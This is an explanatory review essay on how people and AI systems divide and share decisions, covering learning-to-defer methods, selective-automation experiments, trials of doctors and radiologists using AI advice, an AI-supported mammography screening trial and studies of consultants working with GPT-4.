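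Computer scientists have mostly used software to decide who handles each case. In learning to defer, a system learns from past cases whether to make a prediction itself or pass the case to a human expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the method to work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri on systems that can decline to predict, and to Madras and colleagues, who included the human's errors in the calculation. For each case, the system adds each possible decision-maker's expected error to the cost of consulting them, and chooses the one with the lowest total. If the software would be wrong on 12% of similar claims and the assessor on 7%, and her time costs the equivalent of four percentage points of error, the claim goes to her because her total is 11 and the software's is 12.

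A system that chooses who decides each case is hard to train because a tiny change in its estimates can switch a case from one decision-maker to another, and ordinary training methods handle such jumps badly. Researchers therefore train it on a smoother substitute for the true loss, and much of the theory aims to prove that a system that does well on the substitute also assigns cases well.

Recent work relaxes the assumption that experts are always available and always see the same information. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts with limited capacity, so the penalty for sending them another case depends on how busy they are. The system also sees an expert's decisions only on the cases it sends her. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system choose both the expert and the information she receives.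 An expert who does worse than a colleague when both work unaided may be the better choice if a particular document would help her enough to justify providing it.

Most of these methods treat a person's accuracy on a case as fixed, but it may depend on the AI's advice and on which cases reach her. For example, an assessor who knows the software has already settled the easy claims may approach the rest differently.

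### Sorting by the AI's confidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how people respond to AI advice instead of assuming it. The task was to judge whether statements were true or false, and the AI gave a calibrated probability x that each statement was true.

They define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. If the AI decides alone, it classifies the statement as true when x is above 0.5 and false when x is below 0.5, so its accuracy is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best policy lets the AI decide wherever its accuracy exceeds V(x) and gives people the other cases. They measure V(x) directly from data, so they don't need to estimate c and w. V(x) corresponds to joint accuracy in the formula of Fügener and colleagues.

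A person who combined her own information perfectly with the AI's would never do worse than the AI alone, because she could always copy its answer. Assigning some cases to the AI alone therefore improves accuracy only because people use advice imperfectly.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 Americans recruited online each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at another $20. Participants who saw probabilities from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 73.3%.

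However, people and the AI did well on different statements. At x = 0.5, where the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. When people were told that a statement had a 24% chance of being true, they were right about 73% of the time, although they could have reached 76% by always answering "false". People did worse than the AI alone whenever x was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The best policy was therefore to let the AI judge those statements alone and give people the rest, along with the AI's probability.

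V(x) also made it possible to predict the accuracy of policies that nobody had tried. In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements:

| Policy | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
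| People decide everything, seeing the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, seeing one of three levels (a "stoplight") | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Full automation scored 73.3%, higher than every policy in which people decided everything in the second stage. Selective automation with advice scored 1.6 points higher than full automation, so involving people helped. But advice added only 0.2 points to selective automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). The AI's predictions were uncertain for the statements left to people, so its advice on them contained little information.

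When the AI was not allowed to decide any cases, advice was much more useful and raised accuracy by 3.5 points. The stoplight, which shows people only whether a statement is probably false, uncertain or probably true, worked as well as an exact probability.

Selective automation also took less human time. People who judged every statement with advice spent 45 seconds on each. Under selective automation, the average across all statements, including those nobody looked at, was 20 seconds with advice and 16 seconds without it. Advice therefore added four seconds per statement under selective automation, and any benefit was too small to detect.

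The predictions assume that V depends only on the probability people see, and not on how the system selected the case or what other information the AI has. Amin and colleagues object that this assumption typically fails when people and AI share information. It failed slightly here, as people without advice did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people. But the correlation between people's judgements and the AI's was low, at 0.2 or less after controlling for whether the statement was true, and every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The error could be much larger for a profession trained on the same records as its AI.

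Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical classifier that combined each participant's stated probability with the AI's in the best way they could find. It reached 75.3%, barely above selective automation. A better method of combining the two probabilities could therefore add very little, though a real discussion between the participant and the AI might have turned up facts that neither had.

### Why people underused the AI

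People who ignore good advice may distrust the adviser or overrate their own judgment. Accuracy alone doesn't show which, so Agarwal and colleagues compared participants' stated probabilities with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information.

The main problem was that participants were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Perfect reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the AI by only 0.1.

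A simplified calculation shows how this leads people to overrule an AI they trust. Suppose true and false statements are equally common. A participant's own search suggests that a statement is three times as likely to be true as false, while the AI's assessment suggests that it is four times as likely to be false as true. Multiplying the odds gives 3 to 4 that the statement is true, so it is probably false. Participants behaved roughly as if they raised their own odds to the power of 1.6 and the AI's to the power of 0.8. That gives odds of 1.9 to 1 that the statement is true, so the participant overrules the AI. She errs mainly because she treats a quick search as much stronger evidence than it is.

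Earlier work by Agarwal and others found the opposite pattern in radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but judged the value of their own information roughly correctly. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but listen to advice more readily. This is a guess based on two groups doing different tasks. If it is correct, training that helps one group would not address the other's problem.

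People also worked less when the AI's answer was more confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave 50%. Across all statements, seeing the AI's probability reduced their use of searches and other sources by about a tenth. The loss of accuracy was small and concentrated in statements the AI rated as probably false, where people's own evidence became about three percentage points less likely to support the right answer. The AI alone would have done better on those statements anyway.

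People also make errors by giving advice the same weight in every case. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* includes experiments on demand forecasting in which Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to take a fixed weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's. They therefore rely on the algorithm too much when they have information it lacks, and too little when they don't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. An assessor who knows that the software doesn't use photographs of the floor has a reason to overrule it on parquet and to accept its figure for a boiler.

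### What a better model changes

Since V describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could swap in a new AI without running another experiment. They took 5,000 of the statements and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
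| Best selective automation, with advice | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best policy beat full automation by 2.3 points with GPT-4o, but only by about 0.4 with Sol. With Sol, it still assigns about one statement in seven to people, but most of these lie close to the thresholds, where it hardly matters who decides. Requiring a person to make every decision was slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but is more than three points worse with Sol.

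These predictions assume that people would treat Sol's probabilities as they treated GPT-4o's. If people came to see Sol as more reliable and copied it more often, their accuracy with advice would rise towards Sol's own, and there would be even less reason to involve them.

The measured accuracy of 86.4% is probably too low, because the database contains errors. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held for all such disagreements, Sol's real error rate would be nearer 5% than 14%. Twenty cases are too few for a firm estimate, and errors in the database also lower the measured accuracy of people. But the check suggests that some statements now left to people are hard only because the official answer is doubtful.

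### When confidence is a poor guide

Sorting by confidence works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried sorting this way with GPT-5-mini on 1,586 questions that included graduate-level science, reading long texts and detecting deception. They fitted the sorting rules on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, a majority vote of online participants 49.9%, and the best method of sorting questions between them 69.3%.

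People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect sorting would have reached about 78%. The actual rule gained only 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and on deception its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. Yet the researchers found signs that, on deception, people noticed social manipulation and familiar patterns of fraud, while the AI caught technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. Sorting by the kind of threat might therefore work better than sorting by confidence.

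On the questions where the AI was least confident, advice helped people mainly when the AI's top answer was right. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They gained 17 points where the top answer was right and five where it was wrong, though the smaller gain may have been chance. In the formula's terms, c was reasonably high, but people were no better at catching the AI's mistakes.

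All these participants were lay people, like those in the image and fact-checking studies. A trained assessor has a higher h than someone who has just learned the task, and she may know things that are not in the file. The special issue's introduction describes field experiments in which such knowledge helped. Loan evaluators working with an algorithm did better than either alone in all four settings that Wang and colleagues (2025) tested, especially when they overrode the algorithm because its output was inconsistent. At an American car-parts chain, Kesavan and colleagues (2025) found that letting staff adjust the forecasts fed to an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.9% on average. The benefit was greatest for high-margin parts and parts with little sales history, an example of between-task complementarity.

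Knowing things an algorithm doesn't know doesn't always lead an expert to better decisions than the algorithm's. Garcia and colleagues (2025) studied hotel managers who had such knowledge but often left prices unchanged because that was easier. The hotels would have earned more by letting the algorithm set prices.

An employer also has to keep measuring accuracy after it has sorted the cases, and the sorting can make this difficult. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show in a theoretical model that people who can overrule a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, because they learn the true outcome after only some of their decisions. If the insurer refuses a claim, it may never learn what it should have paid. Once the software settles all pipe claims alone, the insurer also stops learning how its assessors would have settled them. It could send a small random sample of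 those claims to an assessor who doesn't see the software's figure, and have a surveyor check the ones where the two figures differ.

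## Experts who receive AI advice: the evidence from medicine

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people. Medicine offers the best evidence on how experts use AI advice, because doctors train for years and researchers can check their diagnoses against later test results or a specialist panel's judgment. Most of this evidence comes from written cases and old scans, with no patient waiting for the answer, but a few studies follow real patients.

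### Radiologists with an AI that outperforms most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment whose results were first circulated in 2023. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists gave the probability of each abnormality and said whether it called for treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 that uses only the image. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

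The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its figures, the radiologists moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did bring them 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Advice helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hindered those who were already confident that nothing was wrong.

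Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to double counting, the same mistake that Amin and colleagues modelled. Radiologists treated the AI's probability as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain abnormality, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 20%, and the AI puts it at 30%. With the weights that the researchers fitted to the radiologists' behaviour, she would raise her estimate to about 30%, because the AI's figure is above the usual 10%. But if she and the AI are both reacting to the same faint shadow, its figure adds little information and she should hardly change her estimate.

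The researchers sorted the readings by how this mistake would affect a radiologist's estimate, then looked at how the AI had actually affected her error. Error is the gap between the probability she gave and the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it averaged 0.22.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her the right way, and no further than it should | 25% | −0.095 |
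| Moves her the right way, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves her the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

Radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. In the fitted model, they raised its evidence to the power of 0.26 and their own odds to the power of 0.88, where an ideal reasoner would use 1 for both. (The online fact-checkers in the previous section used about 0.8 and 1.6.) Giving the AI too little weight made the gains smaller but could not have caused the harm by itself, because a radiologist who moves part of the way in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

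About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data and found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well.

Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should read each X-ray for one common abnormality, and their result was much like the rule with two thresholds. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's figure. Many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees that figure if radiologists combined it correctly with their own reading.

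### Doctors with GPT-4

A chatbot can discuss a case and give reasons, which CheXpert could not. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use reference sources such as Google and the medical guide UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one, and proposed next steps. Markers scored the answers without knowing which doctors had used GPT-4.

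Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a useful small one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but this was based on only 18 answers, three for each case, and the confidence interval for its lead over unaided doctors ran from 2 to 30 points.

The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and 14 of the 50 doctors had used a chatbot at most once before, so poor prompting could plausibly explain the gap. Doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, points out that the trial did not test these explanations.

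### Did later trials close the gap?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to make prompting easier. They used the same six cases and customised GPT-4 to give its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's, point out disagreements, and criticise both. A facilitator showed the 70 doctors how to paste in the whole case. Doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 85% and those who first answered on their own scored 82%, compared with an unaided score of 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than the score of either group with AI.

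The improvement over the 2023 trial is large, but its cause is unclear. The newer participants had more experience with chatbots, for instance, and both the AI's instructions and the way doctors used it had changed. The 75% is the score of the doctors in the 82% group before they consulted the AI, rather than the score of a separate control group. People who expect help may try less hard, but that probably made little difference here, since unaided doctors had scored 74% on the same cases in the earlier trial.

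*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested advice from GPT-5 with 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. They named up to three diagnoses for difficult written cases with images. In one group, each doctor answered, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise. These doctors had the right diagnosis on their list in 25.4% of cases before seeing the suggestion and 57.5% afterwards, compared with 37.2% for the randomised group that never got any help. The gain was therefore 32 percentage points over their own first answers, but 20 points over the unaided group. The doctors with AI may have scored lower at first because they held back effort, though they were also slightly less experienced.

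GPT-5 alone got 77.1%, so advice closed only about half the gap between the doctors and the model. When doctors were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answers in 85 of 178 cases. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so this may somewhat understate how easily doctors are misled. These doctors lost far more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

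Two more randomised studies measured all three arrangements. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh's group asked 92 doctors how to manage patients in five cases, with or without GPT-4. McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 internists 302 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a medical version of Google's PaLM 2. The scores are in a table accompanying *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*.

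| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh's group, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

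The gap has narrowed since the 2023 trial, but doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of these trials. Doctors could close the gap completely by copying every AI answer, so a high share does not prove collaboration. The rows also do not rank the models, because each trial had its own cases and scoring, and doctors in the kidney trial had no competing reference sources.

Training might help doctors use AI better. In a trial in a lower-middle-income country (Qazi and colleagues, 2026, cited by Bentegeac and colleagues), doctors who took a course on AI scored 71.4% with a chatbot and 42.6% without one. This is the largest gain of any trial here, but the trial compares doctors with and without the chatbot, so it doesn't show how much the course added. A trial could measure that by giving every doctor the same chatbot and training only half of them.

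### Who should answer first?

A hospital can show the AI's opinion before or after the doctor forms her own. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to doctors' overall scores. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher (interval 1 to 16).

Part of the reason may be that the doctors influenced the AI. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering what the doctor had written. Yet in a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's list included all three of her diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI answered first, its list matched a doctor's three diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. An AI influenced by the doctor's diagnoses is less likely to catch her mistakes, and she may take its agreement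 as confirmation.

Software can prevent this by generating the AI's opinion before the AI is given the doctor's, and showing it to her only after she has committed to her own. The kidney trial did much the same with fixed suggestions. Its doctors almost never gave up a right answer, but they kept about half of the wrong answers that GPT-5 could have corrected. If a hospital's AI is much more accurate than its doctors, showing the AI's opinion first will probably produce better diagnoses on average. But the hospital would then have no record of the doctor's unaided opinion, which it needs to check whether she catches the AI's errors.

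Order mattered less for radiologists. In one version of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had each radiologist read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. They found no sign in any version that order affected diagnostic quality. A radiologist doesn't learn how much of the AI's information she already has by forming an independent view first.

### Explanations and confidence scores

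An explanation could let a doctor check the AI's reasoning against the patient, or it could just make the AI more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians diagnosed image cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with help from GPT-4. The researchers varied the format of GPT-4's explanations and found that this affected the physicians' accuracy. GPT-4 often made mistakes on these cases, so they were a fair test of advice that doctors should sometimes reject. Whether explanations help therefore depends partly on their format, which may be one reason the pooled studies of 2024 and 2026 reached different answers.

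The customised GPT-4 in the trial by Everett and colleagues also provided explanations, in a commentary on where it and the doctor disagreed. When doctors answered first, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. Doctors who consulted the AI before answering could choose whether to see the commentary, but because the order also differed, we can't tell from the trial how much the explanations contributed.

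The radiologists saw the AI's probability for every finding, and the uncertain ones made their readings worse. Probabilities close to zero improved their accuracy, so a hospital could show only those. But in those cases the AI alone was more accurate still, and the radiologists took about 4% longer when they saw its figure. For this AI, a high-confidence score was more useful for deciding which X-rays a radiologist could skip than for advising her on them.

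Advice also changes how confident doctors are. In the kidney trial, doctors who had seen GPT-5's suggestion reported a median confidence of 7 out of 10, compared with 6 for doctors without AI. Their accuracy had also risen, so the extra confidence may have been justified, but 42% of their final lists still lacked the right diagnosis.

### AI alone on simulated patients

All the chatbot trials above gave doctors a finished summary of the case. In practice, someone must first decide what to ask and which tests to order. A Microsoft study published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, tested these decisions too. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses, debating them and choosing tests. Doctors and the AI both had to request information about simulated patients, and the tests they ordered added to an estimated bill.

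Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Korean journalist 박's *MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026) adds that there were 304 hard cases and that doctors without reference materials got 22% of them right. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that the system's estimated costs were a third to a half of the doctors'.

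None of the reported results involve doctors using MAI-DxO, so the study shows what the AI can do alone but not whether a doctor would improve or worsen its diagnoses. It also provides little evidence about hospital specialists, who normally handle such hard cases but did not take part. According to 凤凰网, much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, and the panel arrangement added to it. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the latest models may do even better.

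The 47% on typical cases is surprisingly low for practising doctors. Microsoft drew these cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, an American database of emergency visits. Ferber and colleagues (2026) used records from the related MIMIC-IV database, limited to eight diagnoses. The physicians in their simulation got 78.1% right, against 87.8% for the AI. The case sets differ too much for a direct comparison, but they show that a doctor's score depends strongly on the simulation, and that the size of the AI's lead also depends on it.

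AI outscored doctors in all eight studies listed in the *Nature Medicine* comment. The study closest to practice, by Brodeur and colleagues (2026), used records of 76 real emergency room patients. OpenAI's o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model worked only from text, and the study did not test doctors using it. A high diagnostic score also does not guarantee safe treatment advice. The comment describes a benchmark of 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, in which the worst of 31 models made recommendations that could have caused severe harm in 22% of cases.

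By contrast, a broader review of 4,609 clinical studies by Chen and colleagues (2026), which Bentegeac and colleagues cite, found that language models beat the human comparison group in only 33% of direct comparisons. They won less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of the studies probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the 33% is likely out of date. The effect of realism is still a good reason to want trials with real patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes the same point about Microsoft's study, which did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft has announced a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

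### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard screening or screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the full results.

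In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first sorted the mammograms by risk, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes. One radiologist read each lower-risk mammogram, and two read each of the others. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to examine. The AI therefore replaced the second radiologist for many women and advised the radiologists who still read the mammograms.

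Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the standard group. The clinical reference service epocrates reports a p-value of 0.031 for this difference. It also reports that 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in each group. The AI group caught more cancers, and its false alarm rate was no higher.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening result and the next appointment and which screening may have missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show only that AI screening was not worse by more than a preset margin, and it did show that.

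These rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Combined with the shares caught, they imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, so AI found them earlier. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment. More encouragingly, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years.

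ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises interim results that showed 44% less screen-reading work. If each standard mammogram takes two readings, that leaves about 1.1 readings per woman.

AI advice did not help the chest radiologists, but this arrangement succeeded in screening. The AI, the images and the task all differed, so the contrast could have several causes. One possibility is that the screening software also decided how much human attention each mammogram received, and radiologists did not have to judge when to rely on it. The trial can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the marks, because every woman in the AI group got both. It also had no AI-alone group, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist improved on the software's readings.

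### Overriding AI in a working hospital

Doctors may treat AI advice differently after working with it for years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their American hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They analysed more than 100,000 scans.

Radiologists agreed with the clot-detection software 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its warnings at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists overruled about half the warnings, treating the software as a source of advice, while others accepted nearly all of them, which is close to automation.

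The number of scans rose by 16%, and the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Diagnoses did not become slower, and patient mortality did not change. If both figures cover the same scans, far fewer radiologists were reading them each month.

The fall in rejected warnings could mean that radiologists had learned when the software was right, or that they had stopped checking it as carefully. Agreement rates can't show which. Mortality rates can't either, unless the errors are both common and deadly, because most scans show no clot and a patient's survival depends on many things besides whether a clot was missed. To find out, specialists would have to reread a sample of the disputed scans, and of the scans on which radiologist and software agreed, without knowing what either had concluded.

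## Writing, analysis and ideas: when AI drafts and people judge

A person and software can each improve a piece of writing, whereas if a radiologist and her software disagree about whether a scan shows a blood clot, one of them is wrong. Suppose the insurer's software drafts a letter explaining why the company will pay €8,600 of a homeowner's €9,000 claim. The assessor keeps most of it, corrects the paragraph that calls the parquet floor laminate, and adds a deadline for objections. The letter now combines the software's clear prose with her knowledge of the floor, and it may be better than either would have written alone.

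A person can keep nine paragraphs of an AI draft and replace the tenth, but must accept or reject a yes-or-no recommendation as a whole. This is a reason to expect synergy more often when people and AI produce something than when they choose between answers. The pooled experiments lean that way, although people and AI were also more evenly matched on creation tasks.

But she has to find the bad paragraph first, which is hard when the whole draft is fluent. Quality also has several dimensions. A letter can be clear, polite and wrong, and a grader who gives it one overall mark may reward the clarity and miss the error. Graders can't judge variety from a single text, because it depends on how much texts differ from one another.

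### Professional writing with ChatGPT

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, with incentives to do them well. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. This group took 40% less time on average, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. The differences between workers also shrank. Two weeks later, the people who had tried ChatGPT were twice as likely as the others to report using it in their real jobs.

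Noy told MIT News that the time savings would be smaller in practice, because people need to check facts and write prompts. The experiment also doesn't show how much the professionals contributed to the better texts, since it didn't compare them with texts written by ChatGPT alone.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in September 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Each consultant first did one task unaided to show their starting level. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with the same model and some training in writing prompts.

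About half of the consultants got work that GPT-4 could do well. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and develop it in 18 steps, which included listing ideas, dividing the market into segments, and writing a press release and a memo to inspire employees. The other half got a case that the researchers designed to be too hard for GPT-4. They had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

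| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: persuasiveness and coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 also reached the last step about 25% sooner. Those in the bottom half on the unaided task gained the most, but the top half gained too. When design students with footwear experience regraded all 18 answers, the gains were slightly larger than in the original grading. But when graders with the same background rated each shoe idea separately for creativity, the gains were only 12% to 14%. GPT-4 may therefore have helped consultants more with developing and presenting their ideas than with the ideas themselves.

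The brand case gives an estimate of w, the share of correct judgements that experts give up when the advice is wrong. If GPT-4 gave wrong advice to everyone who used it, about a sixth of the untrained consultants who would have been right without it gave up the right answer, as did nearly three in ten of those trained to use it. The difference could be chance (p = 0.08), but people who have just learned to use a tool may plausibly hand more of the work to it, and the trained group did finish sooner.

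The graders, who did not know the right answer, found the memos written with GPT-4 more persuasive and coherent than those written without it, even when the recommendation was wrong, so a chief executive who judged the analysis by the writing would have been misled.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged frontier" for the boundary between tasks on which AI helps people and tasks on which it makes them worse. Tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of this boundary. The experiment shows that professionals can follow AI to worse results in their own field. It can't show how often they would do so at work, because it included only one task beyond the frontier, and the researchers adjusted that task through several rounds of testing until it was difficult for GPT-4.

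### Where the frontier lies now

The 2026 journal version still reports only the results with GPT-4. Current models can probably handle the brand case easily, since it mainly required using interview notes to interpret a spreadsheet. If so, consultants who copied the AI's answer would now usually be right, and relying on it would raise their accuracy instead of lowering it as it did in 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a task may move inside the frontier when a new model arrives.

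The frontier may stay uneven even as it moves. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote the AI developer Andrej Karpathy, who links the unevenness to training. Where software can check answers, developers can reward a model for correct ones, and its abilities "spike" around such tasks. Software can't check most business advice. AI may therefore improve more slowly at giving advice than at calculation or programming, and its mistakes in advice are harder to notice.

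A model that can do a task alone may be bad at helping someone else do it. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well leading models did seven realistic work tasks themselves with how well a weaker AI model did them using their guidance. On five tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best helper. On three, the weaker model did better without guidance than with guidance from any other model, and only one model's guidance was better than none on average. The worker and the judges were all AI models, and a person might be better at ignoring bad guidance. Still, an employer choosing an assistant for its staff shouldn't assume that the model that scores best on its own will be the most useful.

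### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

The BCG consultants could use GPT-4 however they liked. Steven Randazzo and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, studied how 244 of them used it on the brand case, drawing on interviews and nearly 5,000 exchanges. They found three working styles. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these by who decides what to do and who decides how to do it.

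| Style | Share | Hands to the AI | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 14% | Background questions, formulas, polishing of finished text | What to do and how to do it, including the analysis |
| Cyborg | 60% | Much of the analysis and drafting, at every stage | What to do, while questioning and redirecting the AI |
| Self-automator | 27% | The whole task, usually in one or two prompts | Supplying the data, and a few small edits |

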